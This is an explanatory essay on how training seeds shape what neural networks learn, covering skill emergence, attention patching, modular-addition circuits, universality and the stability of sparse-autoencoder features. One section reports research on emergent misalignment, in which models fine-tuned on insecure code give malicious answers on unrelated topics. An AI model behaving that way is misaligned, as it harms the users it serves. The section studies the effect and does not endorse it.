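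The restarts replace only the top of a network that could already answer MMLU questions, so they all inherit the same lower layers. The experiment shows that a random start in a small part of a real language model can determine whether the model recovers a skill. It can't show whether the lower layers would also develop differently from seed to seed, whether circuits that form early affect what the network learns later, or how often full training runs would miss the skill. That rate could be higher, because chance would affect more of the network, or lower, because no ordinary run has to fit a random layer onto a finished network.

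### A run can learn the wrong rule

The team trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," an English speaker moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front and asks "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, giving "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules fit every question example in training, so a model can get familiar examples right with either one. The training data also included sentences that the models only had to repeat, and the structure of these sentences favoured one rule or the other.

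The team trained models from 80 random seeds in each setting and tested them on sentences where the rules disagree. When 90% of the sentences to be repeated favoured the correct rule, the three-layer models' scores formed a single peak around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Even when all these sentences favoured the correct rule, some runs still learned the simpler one.

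A model that scores 0% here must have learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently to get every test sentence wrong. The two peaks are therefore more informative than the same split on MMLU, because they show which rule each group follows, though not the internal steps that carry it out.

### When the whole run has failed

Two peaks can also appear because some runs trained worse overall. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained the same language model with eight seeds and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. Five runs ended between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three did worse, ending at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. A plot of almost any skill across these eight runs might show two groups, but that would not mean that three runs lacked a particular circuit.

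*Below the Noise Floor* (2026) describes a similar problem in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one. With one method, five seeds scored 31.5%, 48.7%, 62.2%, 81.1% and 82.0%. The paper calls this a two-peaked distribution, but five scores spread like that are too few to establish one. They do show that a single seed can mislead, since it could make the method look as good as the baseline or far worse.

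A researcher needs to check that the unsuccessful runs are otherwise normal before treating two peaks as evidence of a missing ability. The Qwen result is more convincing than a split in exam scores alone because the general loss has a single peak.

### Finding when an ability appears

These experiments compare finished networks, whereas *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when each run gains an ability and what changes inside it at that moment. It uses the fifty PolyPythias runs, with 154 checkpoints for each.

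For a prompt x with correct next token y\*, let pₜ(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to token y at training step t. The team defines the point of emergence as the smallest t for which

argmax over y of pₜ(y | x) = y\*

A run counts as gaining the ability when the correct token first becomes the model's top choice. One prompt, for example, contains a string of characters followed by the same string without its last character, which the model has to supply. If the correct token is not the top choice at the final checkpoint, the run counts as never having gained the ability.

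The team uses binary search to find the transition in about eight tests, rather than testing every checkpoint. They test the middle checkpoint, then repeat the search in the earlier half if the model answers correctly and in the later half if it doesn't. This works only if a model never loses an ability after gaining it, which the team reports having verified. They estimate the transition as the midpoint between the last failure and the first success. For most of training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the estimate can be wrong by up to 500 steps.

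All ten runs at 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to complete the repeated string, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. The successful runs learned it at widely varying times, though larger models learned it earlier on average. The team found similar variation when models had to complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two named people was receiving something. Many runs never learned this last task, even at roughly the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), in which earlier researchers had found a circuit for it.

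### Copying attention into an earlier checkpoint

An attention head computes a table of weights, S, that sets how much each position in the text draws on every earlier position. This table is its attention pattern. The head then uses these weights to average the information available at those positions, V, giving the output SV. Baherwani and colleagues wanted to know whether changes in S alone could explain the new ability, so they used a form of activation patching:

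1. Take the first checkpoint that answers the prompt correctly and the checkpoint just before it.
2. Run the later checkpoint on the prompt and record each head's attention pattern, S′.
3. Run the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but replace one head's S with S′. The head now outputs S′V, with V still coming from the earlier checkpoint. Record how much the probability of the correct token changes, and repeat for every head.
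4. Keep the 16 heads with the largest effect and patch all of their patterns at once.

Before choosing the 16, the team discarded heads that had come to put more weight on the first token from every position in the prompt. Many heads do this, and the pattern is hard to interpret.

Patching the remaining heads closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. Patching more heads gave a larger improvement, and no single head was enough. In the repeated-string task, one important head learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token the model needed to copy. Both had spread their attention almost evenly in the earlier checkpoint. In the task with two named people, a head moved most of its attention from the wrong name to the right one.

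The result is good evidence that the attention patterns matter for these answers. But it somewhat overstates the recovery, because the team chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt they used to measure it. Choosing the heads on one prompt and patching them on another would be a stricter test.

The experiment also compares two checkpoints from one run rather than a successful seed with an unsuccessful one. This avoids matching heads between separately trained networks, but it excludes runs that never learn the task, because they never produce a successful checkpoint to copy from. Those runs matter most for understanding failure.

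### What one prompt can show

Counting only the top token creates a threshold, like those that started the dispute about sudden jumps. If the correct token's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.21 while a rival's falls from 0.21 to 0.20, the model counts as having gained the ability, though almost nothing has changed. To rule this out, Baherwani and colleagues plotted the probability itself, which stayed very low and then rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so the rise could still be gradual within that interval.

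Relying on single prompts is a bigger problem. The team found that a run learns to answer different prompts for the same task at different times, and used single prompts because this variation made the results harder to analyse. They suggest that a network may learn a procedure once but take longer to learn when to apply it. Whatever the cause, the point of emergence marks when a run learns to answer one prompt correctly, rather than when it gains a general skill. This may be why the timing looks much more random here than in the work of van der Wal and colleagues, who averaged over whole benchmarks and found that broad abilities emerge at a consistent stage of training.

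As a check, the team repeated the patching on several copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models and compared the 16 most effective heads for each pair of prompts. They measured overlap as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both sets. The average overlap was 0.23, equivalent to sharing 6 of 26 distinct heads, compared with about 0.05 for heads chosen at random. It ranged from 0.46 in the original Pythia run to 0.07 in seed 9, which was only 1.4 times the random level. Most runs therefore reuse some of the same heads for different prompts, but the evidence for a single copying circuit is much weaker in some runs than in others.

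All ten runs answered the main copying prompt, but seeds 2, 3 and 8 each failed at least one of the others. Seed 3 is one of the two runs whose loss spiked during training, but the other, seed 4, answered every prompt. In this small sample, then, general trouble during training doesn't explain which runs fell short.

### Learning one row at a time

Natural language has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built a task where they knew the answer. The model sees 16 random bits and has to produce 16 new ones. A fixed matrix A contains a 1 wherever an input bit matters to an output bit, and the rule is

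yᵢ = (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ) mod 2

Each row of A contains three 1s, so every output depends on three inputs. If a row selects bits 2, 5 and 11, and their values are 1, 0 and 1, the sum is 2, which is even, so the output is 0. Knowing only two of the three bits is useless because the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Finding part of the pattern therefore helps a network little, which may help explain why learning stalls.

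As a one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this task, its loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped each time it learned a row. During one of these drops, two heads changed from nearly even attention to picking out the bits for that row. Different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times. Every row has the same number of 1s, so none is obviously easier, and chance is a plausible explanation. But the paper describes sampling the matrix for each training run, so differences between matrices may also have contributed.

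The team then added a bonus to the attention scores wherever A contained a 1, and kept it during training. With eight 1s in each row, a normal model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model with the bonus learned the task in under 1,000. The method comes from *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025), which also found that intervening on attention changes how long a model remains stuck. This is stronger evidence than patching two neighbouring checkpoints, because it changes the course of learning. In this task, finding the right attention pattern clearly causes most of the delay. But the bonus gives every run that pattern, so it does not explain why, without the bonus, one run finds a row sooner than another.

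### Why one seed gets there sooner

Attention might be the last part of a mechanism to develop, rather than the part that held it back. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analyse a simple model that reads T tokens, only one of which matters. It has to learn to attend to that token and also learn how to transform it into the answer. Let w measure its progress on the transformation, and let Δa be how far the attention score of the relevant token exceeds the others. Both start at zero. Early in training they change at approximately these rates, where d is the number of dimensions in each token:

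dw/dt = (1 + Δa) / (T√d)

dΔa/dt = w / (T√d)

While w is zero, nothing pushes attention towards the right token, so the transformation has to improve first. After that, progress on each part speeds up the other, and the loss eventually drops. Copying the finished attention pattern into this model shortly before the drop could greatly improve its answers, even though the slow growth of w caused part of the delay. The same patch wouldn't improve them at the start of training, when w is zero. Patching neighbouring checkpoints, as in the Pythia experiments, can't distinguish this case from one where attention caused the whole delay.

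The equations also predict how long the model stays stuck:

time ≈ (T√d / 2) · ln(ε T√d)

Here ε is the fraction by which the loss must fall to count as escape. With d = 64 and ε = 0.8, doubling the text from 512 to 1,024 tokens makes the wait about 2.2 times as long. The formula explains why some skills take a long time to learn, but it contains nothing that varies between seeds, so it can't explain why two runs with the same data learn them at different times.

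In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers that learned a two-head circuit for finding and continuing an earlier pattern. They fixed one first-layer head so that it attended perfectly to the previous token from the start. The loss still stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, much as before, because the network also had to learn to match the current item with the earlier one and copy the answer to its output.

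In another experiment, the researchers repeatedly trained the same network from the same starting weights, each time leaving only one of its eight second-layer heads active. Every head learned the task, but at a different time. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to develop and the strongest in the full network, which suggests that the heads race to develop and some start in a better position. A better start explains only part of the order, because the second head to develop in the full network was the third slowest when trained alone.

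Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a race among heads could also explain why larger models learn sooner. If each head had an independent 10% chance of finding a pattern by a certain step, the chance that at least one had found it would be 57% with 8 heads and 81% with 16. Adding heads did improve learning in their artificial tasks. But heads in a real network affect one another, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

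Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences between Pythia runs to their starting weights, but each seed also changed the make-up of the batches, so the evidence doesn't show that the weights were responsible. Separating the two would require holding the data fixed, changing a chosen property of the starting weights, and checking whether the capability emerges at a different point in training.

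Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, but studied which circuit a network learns rather than when it learns one. Their three-layer transformer has one head per layer and can solve a pattern-completion task using layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. They varied two starting parameters and recorded which circuit the network learned.

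Even in a network this small, a circuit's starting strength does not predict whether it will win unless you also know what it competes against. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 won when its own parameters started large. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a large starting value for a parameter it doesn't use, and the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needed a large value for a parameter belonging to the circuit in layers 2 and 3. The team thinks this is because strengthening the circuit in layers 2 and 3 suppresses the one in layers 1 and 3, which lets the one in layers 1 and 2 win.

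## Different internal routes to the same behaviour

Musat and colleagues' transformer can learn any of three circuits that perform the same task, so researchers can't tell from correct answers alone which one a run has learned. They have to look inside several runs and compare them.

Researchers who compare training runs usually infer that the task, the data and the architecture (the network's layout) must determine whatever appears in every run, and that differences between runs are due to chance. The related universality hypothesis holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If it is false, researchers will have to study every new model from scratch.

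Runs with different seeds share the same architecture and data, so a structure can recur because of either one, even when the task doesn't need it. For example, recognising cows doesn't require a detector for green backgrounds, but if all the cows in an image classifier's training photographs stand on grass, nearly every run will produce one.

Changing the suspected cause would expose this, but training more seeds would not. A researcher could retrain with photographs of cows on beaches, or keep the original photographs and change the architecture. Comparing the results with those from untrained networks also helps, because learning can't explain a pattern that is present before training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that SAEs and maps of which parts of an input matter most can produce plausible interpretations of networks with random weights.

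### Numbers on a circle

Modular addition is a good task for testing this because small networks learn it perfectly and researchers have worked out much of how they do it. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a clock, for example, p is 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1.

A network represents each number as a list of values, its embedding. After training, the embeddings often contain circles. A circle of frequency k places the number t at the point

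(cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p))

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the numbers are in their usual order, 30° apart. With k = 5, each number is 150° past the one before, so the order around the circle is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7. Both circles work for addition, because adding two numbers adds their angles. With k = 5, the angles for 10 and 3 add up to 1,950°, which is the same direction as 150°, the position of 1.

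*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises the standard account of the final step. The network scores each possible answer c by adding one wave per frequency:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

At the right answer every term equals 1. With p = 59 and only one frequency, the nearest wrong answers still score 0.994, so the network barely separates them from the right one. A second frequency places those wrong answers elsewhere on its own circle and lowers their scores. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo et al., 2024) found that a network restricted to one of its frequencies could not do the task. Its loss was still high with two frequencies and close to zero with three.

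For p = 59 there are 29 different circles, and Ding and colleagues' networks typically kept three to five. There are 23,751 ways to choose four. All the circles work equally well for the task, because multiplying every number by the same amount turns one circle into another and keeps all the sums correct. Which circles a network keeps therefore depends on the starting weights and the choice of training examples, so different seeds lead to different frequencies.

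These differences barely affect which answers are right, but they do change the output scores. *Grokking Can Be Steered* compared networks that shared a data split and differed only in their starting weights. Their full sets of output scores had a correlation of only 0.446. Networks trained with different learning rules (procedures for updating the weights) had correlations between 0.427 and 0.467. Because different starting weights alone give a similar correlation, these figures are not evidence that each learning rule produces its own computation.

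*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. But in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that only 34% of their one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy passed a strict test for circular embeddings. With four layers, 6% did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves. The test probably misses some circles, because it relies on the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and Ding and colleagues show that these can blend several circles. Even so, modular addition does not seem to require a circle.

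### How far the starting weights predict the winners

Random embeddings contain a little of every frequency before training begins. Ding and colleagues measured the starting strength of each frequency, then trained 50 networks from each of ten starting embeddings, varying the other weights and the data split. The stronger a frequency was at the start, the larger the share of runs in which it survived (correlation 0.85). Strong frequencies still died out in some runs, so starting strength alone doesn't determine the outcome of a single run.

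The team also strengthened or weakened one frequency in the starting embedding, then trained the network as usual. A frequency much stronger than the rest survived almost every time, and a much weaker one rarely did. In another experiment, they gave nearly all the strength to two frequencies. The stronger of the two always survived, but the network sometimes revived one of the nearly absent frequencies, and the team could not explain why.

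They also trained a simple classifier to predict whether a frequency would survive, based on its starting strength and its growth over the first few steps. It was right 83.8% of the time. But if four of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that every frequency will die is right 86% of the time, so the classifier's score is good evidence only if the test contained similar numbers of surviving and dying frequencies.

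Theory supports a strong role for the starting weights, at least in simplified networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves that, when the frequencies within a neuron develop independently, the neuron's starting values determine which one becomes dominant. In Ding and colleagues' networks, the frequencies seem to interact, with some pairs helping each other and others competing. This could be one reason why starting strength is an imperfect guide.

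Modular addition comes closer than most cases to passing all three tests for reading noise. The random starting weights predict which of several equivalent frequencies the network uses, and changing those weights changes the choice. But the choice of frequency is only a detail of the mechanism.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues argued that networks can also differ in the algorithm they use, and described two that start from the same circular embeddings. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplying parts of one embedding by parts of the other. The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle, and uses its direction. It needs absolute values, which ordinary network layers can compute easily, but no multiplication.

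For one circle with w = 2πk/p, the two algorithms give these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score depends on how far apart the inputs are. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre of the circle, although their sums are 8 and 10. The Pizza algorithm can't distinguish these pairs with one circle, so it has to rely on other circles where the numbers in each pair are not opposite.

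This lets researchers tell the algorithms apart. Zhong and colleagues compared two example networks that both had perfect accuracy. When they removed all but three circles from each, the Clock network still got every answer right, while the Pizza network fell to 91.4%. With one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8% right and failed at particular distances between the inputs, as its formula predicts. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in that network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

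The difference, however, came mainly from the network's design rather than the seed. The team varied the mix of learned attention and constant attention, which treats all positions alike. Networks with mostly learned attention tended towards Clock, and those with mostly constant attention towards Pizza. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to favour Clock. The paper's abstract says that small changes to the starting weights can also change the algorithm, but its main experiments varied the design. They show that the task allows more than one solution, but provide much less evidence about how often chance alone determines which one a network learns.

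### One algorithm or two?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) question whether Clock and Pizza are really different. They took trained networks of both kinds that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined the pattern of inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention. In both networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation and the pattern formed a flat disc, which is what adding two points on a circle produces. They concluded that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

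The shared disc is good evidence that the networks are more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought. But it describes one layer, and networks that share an early step can handle its result differently. The outputs of these networks still differ. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score of the right answer depends on the distance between the inputs, on a scale where 0 means it depends only on distance and 1 means distance has no influence. Their example Pizza network scored 0.17 and their Clock network 0.85.

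Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also separated the effect of the task from that of the architecture. They trained one plain network that adds the two embeddings together and another that places them side by side. The first produced the same disc, while the second produced a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which needs four dimensions here. Modular addition therefore doesn't require the disc, though a researcher who trained only the first design might have found it with every seed and concluded that it does.

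The number of frequencies a network learns also depends on its architecture. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learns every available frequency. Adding a second layer or trainable embeddings reduces this to a few. The small set of frequencies that recurs across seeds is therefore partly a result of the architecture.

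McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks still carry out one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. If it leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5, it must be 3, 8 or 13. Only 8 is in both lists. In the network, each frequency similarly favours a group of candidate answers, and combining the frequencies leaves one answer clearly ahead. The groups are approximate, since a prime number such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by.

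An algorithm described this loosely might fit almost any network, but the account also predicted that the number of frequencies needed should grow roughly with the logarithm of p. The team found this pattern in Clock, Pizza and plain networks. Whether two runs "work the same way" therefore depends on the level of description. The runs share the general algorithm, but Clock and Pizza networks use different formulas, and even two seeds of one design use different frequencies.

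### The same timing, different layers

Language models have no formula to compare against, so researchers need other ways to decide whether two runs share a mechanism. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes comparing components in five respects: what they do, when they develop, where they sit in the model, which other components they work with, and how they are arranged in the space of weights. Two components that match in one respect may differ in another.

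Trott studied when and where 1-back attention heads, which attend from each token to the one just before it, develop in Pythia models. The study covered nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each head, he measured the average share of its attention that went to the previous token while the model read English stories. In all 36 models, the strongest head began to specialise around step 1,000. Its attention to the previous token followed nearly the same curve over training in different seeds of one size (average correlation 0.99) and a similar curve across sizes (0.95).

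Those correlations somewhat overstate how closely the curves agree, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. Trott also had no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so he could not have seen small differences in timing within that interval. But the result is clearly different from that of Baherwani and colleagues, who found that runs learned to answer single prompts at widely varying times. A basic attention pattern may form at about the same time across runs even if it becomes useful for a particular prompt at different times.

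Position varied more. In the six-layer, 14-million-parameter models, the strongest 1-back heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. The order of heads within a layer is only a matter of labelling, but the layer matters because a head in layer 4 can use the output of layer 3 and not the other way round.

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found the same split for a more meaningful skill, distinguishing the senses of an ambiguous word. For example, "lamb" is an animal in "friendly lamb" and meat in "marinated lamb". They tested how well the distance between a model's internal representations of two such uses predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. In all nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model, these predictions improved sharply at similar points in training. Attention from the ambiguous word to the word that clarifies it increased most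 between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head with the strongest such attention was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

To check that such heads matter, the researchers disabled two of them in the original run, both in layer 3. Averaged over training, this removed about a fifth more of the model's performance than disabling other heads in the layer. They did not repeat this test on the nine seeds, so the evidence for each head's role in those runs is its attention pattern. The skill was also weak, as the original model's distances explained only 15% of the variation in people's ratings. The 410-million-parameter model's distances explained 52%, but disabling six selected heads in that model had almost no effect, perhaps because other heads performed the same function.

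The two studies are not independent evidence, because both use the same Pythia seeds and the heads may overlap. When Rivière and Trott changed "marinated lamb" to "marinated kind of lamb", one of the two heads from the original run attended mainly to the previous word, "of", rather than to "marinated". The split between layers 3 and 4 in both studies may therefore be a single finding about 1-back heads.

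The components that produce a behaviour can also change within a run. One of the two heads mattered more early in training, and the other mattered more later. Tigges and colleagues described a similar pattern in 2024 after following circuits through training and across model sizes. As Biderman and colleagues summarise it, the overall mechanism was consistent, but the components taking part kept changing.

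These heads may develop at similar times across the Pythia models because the task of predicting the next token fixes their timing, though not their position. But the models also share their training text and have closely related designs, and either could explain the timing. Training a similar model on different text, or changing how the step size varies over training, would help to separate these explanations.

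### Fine-tuning with more than one seed

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have looked for internal features associated with it. To check informally whether these features depend on the random seed, researchers fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model three times each and listed the 200 features that changed most in each run. The three Llama lists shared 145 features, including all ten that the researchers had linked to misalignment. The three Qwen lists shared 158, but these included only five of the ten features linked to misalignment in that model.

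This is a lot of overlap, but the runs for each model started from the same trained weights, so they could have inherited the features rather than arrived at them separately. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* gives some support to this explanation. It found that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets led to the same direction in the model's internal activity. This direction represents misalignment in general and is also more influential on the text used in the original training.

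The same paper also found a solution other than the general direction. Adding a KL divergence loss, which penalises differences between two sets of output probabilities, produced a model that learned the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. The general solution had a lower loss and was more robust to perturbations, which may be why ordinary training keeps producing it even though the task doesn't require it.

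The behaviour is less consistent than these features suggest. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, using two seeds each. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. The increase in misalignment from insecure code was statistically significant with both seeds in two models, with one seed in three, and with neither in seven.

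| Model | Extra misalignment, first seed | Extra misalignment, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

In the three models in the lower rows, the effect had the same direction with both seeds but varied in size, and with two seeds per model it is hard to say by how much. These models did not clearly become misaligned with one seed and stay aligned with the other, since Llama's non-significant 0.99 is almost the same as Qwen3-235B's significant 1.02. The second seed gave the larger effect in all five models. By chance, the same seed would give the larger effect in all five about one time in 16. If the seed put the training examples in the same order for every model, that order might be responsible,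 but five models are too few to tell.

The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. Qwen3-235B showed no significant effect until after step 24 of about 40 with one seed, and until after step 12 with the other. Schreiber and Goldstein did not compare the models' internal features, so we don't know whether the runs with larger effects moved further along the shared direction or changed in some other way.

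### What a single model leaves open

Biderman and colleagues complain that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they usually don't know whether the same model trained with another seed would have it. In the paper's example, the claim that neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects may describe an accident of one run. Biderman and colleagues want explanations at a level of detail where they hold across runs.

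Trott considers the reply that interpretability might only aim to explain individual models. Someone checking whether one deployed system is safe needs to understand that system's circuits, even if no other training run would produce them. Automated tools might also make it easier to study each new model separately. Trott answers that most of the field does want general findings, and that researchers would still need a theory of what makes two models alike. His answer works for claims about language models in general, but it doesn't make a single-model safety check any less useful.

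Even a few more seeds considerably strengthen general claims. A circuit found in the only run studied could still be missing from up to 95% of runs, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it appears in all of five independent runs, that limit falls to 45%. If it appears in all of ten, the limit falls to 26%, which is enough to show that the circuit is common but not that it is universal.

Researchers with several training runs can also compare differences in mechanism with differences in behaviour. Biderman and colleagues describe work by Li and colleagues (2025), who trained hundreds of small models and found that particular attention patterns were correlated with particular behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They also cite Chen and colleagues, who found that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of sentence structure shortly before their grammar improves. Chen and colleagues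 then changed when this representation appeared and confirmed that it led to the improvement.

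## Variation added by the interpretability method

Several common interpretability methods give different results when run twice on the same network, so a difference they find between two training runs may come from the method rather than the networks. Suppose a researcher trains one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each of two networks and finds that only 40% of the features match. If two SAEs trained on the same network also match on only 40% of their features, the result is no evidence that the networks differ.

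The interpretability tool can also create agreement between the features it finds. Balagansky and colleagues reported success in matching sparse autoencoder (SAE) features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection used for that work had started from the same random seed. Some of the agreement therefore probably came from the shared seed.

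### Separating the network from the tool

In a crossed design, the researcher takes a measurement for every combination of network, tool seed and data sample. The tool seed fixes the method's random choices, such as an SAE's starting weights, and the data sample is the set of prompts or images on which the researcher runs the method. For example, 10 networks, 5 tool seeds and 4 data samples give 200 measurements. The measured quantity has to mean the same thing in every network, so it could be the share of a circuit's effect that passes through layer 3, but not the activity of neuron 7.

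Each measurement is then a sum of separate shifts:

y = average + network + tool seed + data sample + interactions + remainder

An interaction is a shift that appears only in a particular combination, such as an SAE seed that gives a high value in one network and a low value in another. If the shifts are independent, their variances add up to the total variance. The figures below are invented and are given in squared percentage points.

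| Source of variation (invented figures) | Variance |
|---|---|
| Network | 9 |
| Data sample, same shift in every network | 12 |
| Tool seed, same shift in every network | 1 |
| Network and tool seed together | 6 |
| Network and data sample together | 4 |
| Remainder | 4 |
| Total | 36 |

A researcher who measures each network once, with a new tool seed and new data each time, finds a standard deviation of 6 points between networks, or a variance of 36. Differences between the networks themselves account for only 9 of that, or a quarter. Using the same data sample and tool seed for every network removes the shifts that all networks share and reduces the variance to 9 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 23, of which the networks account for 39%.

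Averaging each network over all 20 combinations of tool seed and data sample shrinks the other terms further. The variance between the averages is 9 + 6/5 + 4/4 + 4/20 = 11.4, and differences between the networks account for 79% of it. Training more networks would not have helped, because each new network would have had its own measurement error.

Averaging results over an interpretability method's random seeds can't remove a bias that all the seeds share. If the method always overestimates the role of attention heads, the average of 50 runs will overestimate it too.

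### Two SAEs on one model

Paulo and Belrose measured the variation that comes from the interpretability tool's random seed. They trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 features each on one layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, using the same data in the same order. Only the SAEs' starting weights differed.

Each SAE feature has two directions. The encoder direction determines when the feature activates, and the decoder direction is what the feature contributes when the SAE rebuilds the model's activity. The order of features is arbitrary, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs them one to one to maximize their average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. The researchers counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when paired by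 encoder direction and by decoder direction, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the figure was 30%. The similarities on Pythia fell into two clusters, so most features either closely matched a feature in the other SAE or resembled none of them.

The overlap between seeds also depends on the SAE's design. Earlier studies found that more than 90% of features were shared between seeds on GPT-2, but they used smaller SAEs of an older type, which penalizes feature activity. Many newer SAEs use TopK, a rule that keeps only the k most active features for each input. Paulo and Belrose found that the older type was more stable even at the same level of activity. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding features or raising k reduced it.

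In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) repeated the comparison at three SAE sizes. They trained the SAEs on Gemini embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts. The last column of the table counts features that also have a match in every larger SAE they trained.

| Features in the SAE | Active at once | Matched with another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
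|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

The share of matched features falls sharply as the SAE grows, but the number of matched features rises from 470 to 17,856. Each size had only one alternate seed. The number of active features also doubled at the largest size, and Paulo and Belrose found that this change alone lowers overlap, so size may not explain the whole drop from 87.0% to 54.5%. The 54.5% doesn't contradict the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for an SAE of the same size, because Peng and colleagues compared only the decoder directions, which is an easier test, and studied a different model.

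Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs with 131,072 features on two different embedding models, matching features by when they activate. About 11,000 features (8%) matched. Measuring how much of the mismatch comes from the models would require applying the same test to two SAEs of this size trained on one model with different seeds, but the team compared seeds only up to 32,768 features.

### Artefacts, or a sample of a larger set

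Features that appear with only one seed could be artefacts. The SAE may have more features than it can use well, and training would then fill the spare ones with whatever reduces the error from that seed's starting point. Alternatively, the model may have far more real features than any SAE has room for, so each seed yields a different selection of the less common ones.

When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. The simplest version of the second reading, in which each SAE includes every real feature with the same independent probability of 42%, is therefore wrong. Under that version, a feature found by one SAE would be missing from all eight others only about 1% of the time (0.58⁸).

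A mixture fits better, and it would match the data if 38% of an SAE's features appeared with every seed and each of the others had a 7% chance of appearing with any given seed. If those others were all real, there would have to be roughly 290,000 of them, because each SAE would contain about 20,000, or 7% of the total. With two unknowns and two data points, this calculation would fit almost anything, but it gives a rough idea of how many rare features there would need to be.

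Peng and colleagues develop this reading into a theory. They assume that the model represents each text as a sum of a few basic features from a very large set. Under further assumptions about how the features occur together, they prove that an SAE with the right number of active features recovers the most common ones, and that larger SAEs recover more. The theory predicts that common features survive when the SAE grows. In the Gemini SAEs with 16,384 features or more, a randomly chosen surviving feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-surviving one about 80% of the time. Pairs of SAEs trained on different mixtures of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, although most of these mixtures had some text in common.

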